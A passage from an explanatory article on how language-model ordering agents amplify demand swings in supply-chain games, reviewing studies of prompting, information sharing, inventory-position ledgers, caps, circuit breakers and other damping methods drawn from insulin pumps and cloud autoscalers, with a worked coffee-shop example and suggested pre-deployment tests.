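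Among the stronger models, costs rose by 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for Qwen, and fell by 15 percent for Llama 4. The researchers call the effect on these models negligible, which their own figures contradict. If these were sets of 30 games that varied as much as the longer ones, chance could explain the changes for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 but not the change for Qwen. A firm would have to test a new wording separately on every model it uses.

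In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a person refine the agent's prompt over several rounds of structured dialogue with the model to improve its reasoning. In 36-week beer games, this made GPT-4o's orders less variable and lowered total costs, mostly at the distributor and the manufacturer. It also worked better than telling the model to reason step by step or giving it reference texts to look up. The person's understanding of the game may have entered the prompt, so the result is best seen as a gain from human help.

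Zhao and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging slow, deliberate thinking lowered Qwen-2.5's anchoring score in the one-day newsvendor task from 0.7 to about 0.26. With average demand of 100 and a best order of 140, that would move the model's order from 112 to about 130. Like the other newsvendor results, this one does not show whether an agent counts its supply line.

### Sharing information

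Long and colleagues added a program with access to data from the whole chain, which passed selected data to the agents but made no decisions. Telling every agent the current week's customer demand, which normally only the retailer sees, lowered costs for all four models in the first table by 7 to 38 percent. This remedy works especially well in the standard game because demand stays at 8 from week 5 onwards, so the current figure is a perfect forecast. Sharing demand lowered costs very little further for GPT-5 mini once it had a budget cap.

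Giving the agents more data did not always help. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility brought the total saving for GPT-4o mini to 69 percent, but stronger models did worse with this addition than with current demand alone. The researchers think the extra data distracted these models. The analysis may also have misled them. In week 7, the last five demand figures are 4, 4, 8, 8 and 8, which look volatile even though demand has changed only once and will not change again. An agent that acted on this apparent volatility would hold extra stock it did not need.

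According to Long and colleagues, data on inventory position or goods in the pipeline helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. But Jiang and colleagues found that the variance of orders fell significantly for every model when they showed each agent the stock and backlog of the other stages.

| Model | Fall in mean variance of orders | Fall in median variance of orders |
|---|---|---|
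| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 14% |

The mean fell further than the median for every model, so the shared data did most to prevent extreme swings.

Zhao and colleagues also found that information about partners reduced amplification. Qwen-2.5's two scores, which compare standard deviations, fell from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's amplification fell almost to zero, apparently because the agents began to copy one another's orders. A score near zero does not necessarily mean that agents are ordering well, because an agent that copies its partners can keep ordering steadily while its own stock runs out.

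The results may conflict because the games differed. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, demand varied at random around a fixed average, and a distributor that could see the wholesaler's stock could recognise a large order as a temporary refill. In the standard game, demand doubles permanently and every stage does need more beer, so data showing low stocks all along the chain might encourage agents to over-order. This is only a possible explanation, because Long and colleagues give no figures for sharing inventory data and do not make clear whether the agents saw their own pipeline, their partners' or both. The evidence that such data can help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

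Companies are often unwilling to share information with a whole supply chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested sharing between only two neighbouring stages. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B, and ran 32 games of 20 periods for each arrangement. Sharing between one pair brought benefits comparable to those of sharing along the whole chain. If this holds in practice, a firm could get much of the gain from an agreement with a single supplier. However, the short paper gives no figures for either benefit, so the two could still differ considerably.

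The same team took a chain of Llama agents and replaced the two that shared data with stronger models. The variance of orders fell to about the level of a chain run entirely by Qwen. According to an earlier abstract of *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, such gains have an upper limit. In the experiments described above, upgrading a single agent in the middle of the chain raised total costs. The two results don't conflict, because the later one concerns the variance of orders rather than total costs, and its two upgraded agents could see each other's data.

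### Negotiating before ordering

Agents that share data still decide alone. Jannelli, Schoepf and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, studied language-model agents that try to reach a consensus. In demand planning, for example, companies along a chain would agree on order quantities. Jiang and colleagues cite this work as a way to reduce the bullwhip effect, and Joo and colleagues also say that negotiating agents can reduce it, but neither group says by how much.

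Negotiation should help somewhat, because the retailer can explain how much of a large order is a one-off refill. But the retailer might exaggerate its needs if beer is scarce, as the shops in the rationing example did, and several rounds of talks would add to the delay.

Letting agents communicate does not by itself guarantee steady orders. In Amar's games, the four agents could post messages on a public board, and between 170 and 207 of each model's 288 messages appeared to share orders, stock or forecasts, but the agents still amplified demand. They did not have to agree on anything, and each read the messages a period late. All the games included the board, so they do not show whether orders would have been less steady without it.

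### With and without the inventory position

The stability calculations suggest a much simpler remedy. A program adds up the agent's stock and pending orders, subtracts its backlog, and puts the result in the prompt. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of the same ordering agent with and without this number. Joo and colleagues proposed such a comparison after the typhoon study, and Long and colleagues mention inventory position but don't give enough detail to show whether the number helps.

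A useful experiment would have at least three versions. The first would show the agent its stock, backlog and incoming order, the second would add a list of every order still on its way, and the third would also add the inventory position. If the agent improved when given the list, it had lacked information, and if it improved further when given the inventory position, it had the facts but failed to combine them. If neither addition helped, the likely fault would be a poor target or an excessive response to shortages, and the next step would be to supply the target as well.

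*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) comes closest to this design. It compares a language model working alone, a capped order-up-to rule, and a language model that receives the rule's recommendation and may override it. The recommendation already subtracts goods in transit from the target. But it also includes a forecast, a target and an upper limit on the order, so if the model orders better with the recommendation, the comparison can't show which of these parts caused the improvement.

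An experimenter would need about 27 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent change in average cost if the model is as consistent as the untrained Qwen-3 4B, and about 80 if it is as erratic as GPT-5 mini. The games should also run well beyond 25 weeks, long enough to cover several full swings.

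## Damping in deployed controllers and what carries over to agents

Long and colleagues report that showing language-model agents data such as their inventory position helped little, but other automatic systems have relied on similar calculations for years. The table lists damping methods from those systems and rates the case for using each on AI agents. "Tested" means researchers have tried the method on language-model agents, "theory" means the calculations in earlier sections support it, and "plausible" means it has neither kind of support yet.

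| Method | Where it comes from | Case for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Counting pending actions | Insulin pumps | Theory, though showing agents the figure has helped little |
| Correcting part of the gap | Insulin dosing, stock control | Theory |
| Ignoring small gaps | Cloud autoscalers | Plausible |
| Waiting before a cut | Cloud autoscalers | Plausible |
| Retrying after growing, random waits | Computer networks | Theory |
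| Capping orders or spending | Insulin pumps, trading | Tested |
| Circuit breakers | Exchanges, web services | Plausible |
| Model sets targets, fixed rule acts | Robots, vehicles, industrial control | Tested in robots and vehicles, with stability mostly unproven |

### Counting what is under way

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Each dose works for hours, so a second dose taken too soon can push glucose dangerously low. To prevent this, pumps track *insulin on board*, an estimate of the insulin still active from earlier doses. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* calculates this as a steady decline, so if insulin lasts four hours, a 10-unit dose counts as 5 units after two hours. The pump subtracts the insulin on board from any new correction dose.

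Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the target is 120. At noon the reading is 220, so the patient takes 2 units. At one o'clock the reading is 195. Based on that reading alone, the patient needs another 1.5 units. But 1.5 of the first 2 units are still active, so the correct dose is zero. A patient who took the extra 1.5 units would end up at 45, which is dangerously low.

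If the duration were set to two hours instead of four, the pump would count only 1 active unit at one o'clock and suggest half a unit too much. According to *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, there is no agreed standard for this setting, and many patients and clinicians enter too short a time. The coffee-shop agent made the same mistake when it crossed orders off its list on their due dates.

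A pump cannot measure the insulin left in the body, so it has to estimate the amount from the time since each dose. A shop can track outstanding orders more reliably because it can record when goods arrive. For an ordering agent, a program outside the model can keep a *ledger* of open orders. The program adds an entry when the agent places an order and removes it only when the goods arrive or the supplier confirms a cancellation. It puts the total in every prompt, so the agent cannot lose track of an order when old text drops out of its context window.

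The ledger also has to include everyone else's orders. The CamAPS FX insulin system shows users a figure for active insulin that leaves out what the algorithm delivers automatically, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*. A restocking ledger that omitted the baristas' own purchases would have a similar gap.

Simulations support counting the insulin still active in the body. In *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, adding an estimate of this insulin to a standard controller improved control and avoided low blood glucose. Evidence from patients is harder to interpret. Rossetti, Quirós and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 20 people, reported in *Closed-Loop Control of Postprandial Glycemia Using an Insulin-on-Board Limitation*. They compared a whole new algorithm with ordinary pump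 therapy, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the limit on active insulin.

In the typhoon study, Joo and colleagues ran one supply chain on Sterman's average human settings for ordering stock, which count a third of the supply line, and another on an order-up-to rule, which counts all of it. In normal weather, the first chain's bullwhip ratio rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory, and it cost 1,336 per run. The order-up-to chain cost 594 and barely amplified demand. The two rules also differ in their forecasts, targets and gains, so counting the whole supply line explains only part of the difference.

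### Correcting part of the gap

A controller can also act on only a fraction of the gap it measures. For example, the dosing rule in *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* subtracts insulin on board from the required dose, then multiplies the result by a factor that slows delivery for safety.

Too much damping also does harm. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* describes a controller with an adjustable penalty on changes in the dose. In simulated patients, a penalty below 0.125 brought a high risk of low glucose, and one above 1.25 left glucose too high. Time in the healthy range was already falling at penalties above 0.5.

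Partial correction reduced the cost of over-reaction in the typhoon simulation. When the importer held a buffer four times the expected shortage, the warning added 110.9 to the order-up-to chain's costs but only 45.1 to those of the chain on human settings. The chain on human settings closed about a quarter of any gap per day, so it had ordered only part of the buffer before the warning ended. But Sonnet, which closed less than a tenth of a gap per day, lost the most of the four language models. A low gain limits how fast an agent corrects its stock, but it doesn't limit how much the agent adds in response to a warning.

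An operator can't reliably set a language model's gain by asking it to be cautious. It is safer to let the model supply a forecast or a target and have a program calculate the order.

### Tolerances and waiting periods

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on many machines. Its autoscaler adds copies of a program when the load rises and removes them when it falls. Every 15 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it applies this formula:

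desired copies = current copies × current reading ÷ target reading, rounded up

In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies of a program use 90 percent of their processor allowance and the target is 75 percent, so the formula gives 50 × 90/75 = 60 copies. The formula is meant to close the whole gap at once, so other parts of the design have to prevent swings.

One damping mechanism is a form of supply-line counting. Fifteen seconds later, the ten new copies may still be starting up while the first 50 remain at 90 percent. The formula would then give 60 × 90/75 = 72 copies, and 87 at the next reading. But when a scale-up depends on processor use, the autoscaler counts the new copies in the average as using none. The average is then 50 × 90/60 = 75 percent, which is the target, so the autoscaler requests no more copies.

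The autoscaler also has a *dead band*, a range in which it does nothing. By default, this covers readings within 10 percent of the target, here between 67.5 and 82.5 percent. Before removing copies, the autoscaler applies a *stabilisation window*, in which it follows the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes. This keeps it from removing copies during a brief lull and soon having to start them again. It adds copies without this wait.

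Operators can also limit the speed of change. In one setting described in Kubernetes' design document *KEP-853*, the autoscaler may remove 4 copies or 10 percent of them per minute, whichever is more, so going from 80 copies to 10 takes 14 minutes. The document describes users who want to grow as fast as possible and shrink very gradually. This makes sense for a web service, where too few copies can mean an outage and spare ones cost a few minutes' rent. The same approach could be expensive for a café ordering bread, because spare bread gets thrown away.

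These documents explain the design but don't measure how much each part reduces swings. A dead band also needs adjusting before it is used for restocking, because a shop that orders nothing runs down its stock, while a web service keeps running if its autoscaler does nothing. An agent that waits for a large gap and then fills it will order in batches, much as Amar observed when agents counted incoming goods but reacted in bursts. A restocking program should therefore keep replacing sales every week and apply the dead band only to the extra correction.

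### Retries at random intervals

A program that gets no answer can use *exponential backoff*, waiting longer before each new attempt, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. Choosing a random moment within each wait keeps programs from retrying at the same time. If 1,000 agents hit an error at the same instant and all retry after exactly 8 seconds, the server gets 1,000 requests at once. If each agent picks a random moment within the 8 seconds, the server gets about 125 requests a second.

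Spreading retries over time does not reduce their number. In the retry storm described earlier, customers kept sending 800 new requests a second, so longer waits would only move each retry to an equally crowded later second. A retry budget of one retry for every ten first attempts would help more, because it would cap the load at 880 requests a second, which the service could handle.

An ordering agent also needs to attach a unique number to each order so that the supplier's system recognises a repeat. Otherwise a retry may create a second order.

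The main support for random timing comes from the calculations for staggered buyers. Fewer of Luna's calls failed after Amar lengthened the waits between retries and reduced the number of simultaneous calls, but the games don't show how much the longer waits contributed.

### Caps and circuit breakers

Some insulin systems cap the total amount of active insulin instead of only the size of a dose. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) builds on a safety layer that uses such a cap to stop the controller from over-reacting. An earlier method set the cap for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, whereas the new algorithm adjusts it throughout the day, with one strategy for fasting and another for the hours after a meal. A shop could similarly raise its cap for a promotion that a manager has entered in advance and keep a tighter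 cap in ordinary weeks.

Among language-model agents, a fixed budget lowered costs in the beer game.

A *circuit breaker* is a hard stop that resets itself. In a web service, it counts recent failures and blocks further calls once they pass a limit. After a set time, it allows one trial call and resumes normal service if that call succeeds. A circuit breaker for an ordering agent could trip when the ledger shows orders far out of line with sales. Knight Capital did not make a similar comparison between the orders entering and leaving its router.

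Designers need to plan what happens after a stop as carefully as what triggers it. An exchange can pause trading for five seconds, but a shop keeps selling coffee while its ordering agent is stopped. Stopping all orders would create a shortage three weeks later. When the breaker trips, it should instead switch ordering to a simple rule, such as reordering what sold each week, and alert a person.

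### When damping adds delay

Several of these methods make an agent wait, and waiting can cause the swings they are meant to prevent. For an agent that ignores its supply line, increasing the extra delay from one period to two lowers the stability limit on the gain from 1 to 0.618. An agent that corrects 80 percent of each gap therefore becomes unstable.

Smoothing has a similar but milder effect. Suppose the same agent, with one further period of delay, averages its last three stock counts to avoid reacting to a single miscount. The average is one period old, and by the same kind of calculation the limit is about 0.71. By contrast, averaging *demand* over a longer period reduces amplification.

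Human approval can delay the recording of requests as well as the delivery of goods. A full ledger makes any gain between 0 and 2 stable, however long deliveries take, but only if the program records each request immediately. If an agent orders daily and the program records each request only after a manager approves it the next day, the upper limit falls from 2 to 1. A two-day wait lowers it to 0.618. Recording requests as soon as the agent makes them restores the limit to 2, though approval still delays the goods.

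An approval queue also creates batches. If an agent asks for 2 units an hour through an eight-hour day and a manager approves everything at five o'clock, the supplier receives orders for 16 units in one hour and none in the other seven. Demand was constant, but the hourly orders have a variance of 28. Reviewing only unusually large orders avoids most of this, but a large order may be the right response to a real shock, and the review will delay it.

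### A slow model above a fast controller

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey language models in robots, vehicles, factories and communication networks. They recommend that the model act as a slow supervisor that chooses goals, limits or settings, while a fast conventional controller acts on them and keeps the system stable. They argue that guarantees get weaker the more directly a model controls the action. Researchers have tried this arrangement in robots and vehicles. In LanguageMPC, for example, a language model's high-level driving decisions adjust the settings of a conventional controller.

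Du and Chan treat the model's response time as a delay, its failed calls as lost messages, and its plausible falsehoods as disturbances, all problems that control engineers already know. When a call fails, the controller keeps its previous setting. Amar's program instead turned each failed call into an order for zero. For a shop, the setting to keep is the forecast or the target rather than the last order, which may have been a one-off refill.

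Du and Chan also give conditions under which the arrangement should work. If the inner controller can absorb limited disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the system should stay within a band around its goal. The band is wider when the errors are larger or the calls are further apart. They present this as a design template, not a theorem, and concede that the condition on errors is generally unproven, because a model can be confident and wrong. They find almost no formal stability proofs for such systems, and no benchmark that measures whether the loop stays stable.

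In restocking, a program can impose the missing limit by rejecting forecasts outside a set range. The supervisor can still cause trouble within that range, because every change in its forecast changes the orders. Du and Chan keep models out of the inner loop partly because of speed, which hardly matters for a shop that orders once a week, but the models' random and occasionally wrong answers still matter just as much.

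In *AIDCare*, a 2026 proof of concept for diabetes care, an AI system estimates the carbohydrate in a meal from an image, and the patient confirms the figure. A fixed formula then calculates the dose, subtracts insulin on board and applies a maximum. Clinicians set the patient's factors and lock them.

### A restocking agent worked through

The coffee shop from the first section can show how these parts fit together. It sells 10 jars a week, wants 30 on the shelf and waits three weeks for deliveries. A language model reads the sales records and local news and supplies one number, the expected weekly sales *F*. A program keeps the ledger and calculates the order:

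order = F + 0.5 × (30 + 2F − inventory position)

The 2*F* accounts for the two weeks of orders that are normally still on their way at the Monday count. The program always orders between 0 and 25 jars. In a normal week, *F* is 10, the inventory position is 50, and the order is 10.

One Monday, the model misreads a festival in another town as a local one and reports an *F* of 40. The formula gives 40 + 0.5 × (110 − 50) = 70 jars, and the cap cuts this to 25. The next week *F* returns to 10, and the ledger already includes the surplus, so the program orders less. The stock on the shelf peaks at 45 jars.

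The cap helps less when sales really double to 20 a week. The table compares four versions of the rule, assuming the model detects the change after one week and customers wait for out-of-stock jars. A jar-week is one jar still owed at the end of one week.

| Share of gap corrected | Cap on each order | Highest stock after the false alarm | Jar-weeks owed after sales double |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 120 | 30 |
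| Half | None | 90 | 35 |
| Half | 25 jars | 45 | 60 |
| Half | 15 jars | 35 | Grows without end |

No rule can avoid the first 30 jar-weeks of backlog, because nothing ordered after the change arrives in time. The backlog totals 35 jar-weeks without a cap and 60 with a cap of 25. With a cap of 15, the shop falls 5 jars further behind every week.

A manager can recover some of that loss. Suppose the program sends the first 25 jars immediately and holds the rest for approval, which takes a week. The total then falls from 60 jar-weeks to 45, and the manager can refuse the excess after a false alarm. The ledger has to include the jars awaiting approval. Otherwise, when 10 jars are waiting, the program will request 5 of them again the next Monday.

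A cap on each order does not stop a repeated mistake. If the model's output stayed at 40, the shop would gain 15 surplus jars a week. A further limit of 100 jars on the inventory position, counted after ordering, would stop the surplus at 40 jars. It would still allow for a real doubling of sales, which needs 90 jars.

Nobody has tested this combination on a language-model agent. The ledger and the partial correction rest on theory, and the published tests of caps used a budget for the whole game instead of a limit on each order. The figures also assume that the ledger is accurate and that the supplier always delivers on time.

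### Tests before deployment

A firm can run most of the useful checks in a simulation of its own shop. One check is to change demand once and hold it at the new level, as in the standard beer game. The run should cover several full swings, which takes at least 30 weeks with the coffee shop's delay, and the firm should record the largest order, the highest stock and the jars owed. It should test a drop in demand in a separate run, because an agent that cannot return goods has to wait for customers to buy them.

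Measuring the effect of a false alarm requires two runs that differ only in the warning. This is difficult with language models because their answers can vary even when the prompt is the same. Joo and colleagues therefore stored each answer and reused it whenever the model, the demand sequence, the day, the company and every word of the prompt were the same. This kept the runs identical until the warnings differed. They also advise checking whether agents stock up even when the event does not directly affect them.

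Running an agent repeatedly under identical conditions shows how much its behavior varies on its own. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in 100 goes badly wrong, a firm needs about 300 runs without a failure, ten times as many runs as Long and colleagues used.

The firm should also check that the agent orders less when more goods are on the way. Joo and colleagues suggest a regression on the agent's past orders, but paired prompts are more direct. The firm can give the agent the same stock, sales and history twice, once with 20 jars on order and once with 30, and repeat each version enough times to average out the randomness. It can then test a third version, with 20 jars on order and ten more on the shelf. An agent that counts its whole supply line will reduce its order by the same amount whether the ten extra jars are on order or on the shelf. If a fixed formula calculates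 the order, this test checks the program, and the model needs testing only if it can override the result.

None of these runs covers faults in the surroundings, so the firm should also simulate a late delivery, a failed call and a confirmation that never arrives. The simulation can remain useful after launch. Du and Chan recommend a *digital twin*, a simulation that runs alongside the real system and tests each proposal before the system acts on it.

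The firm should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. In the coding tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing that software mattered more than changing the model.
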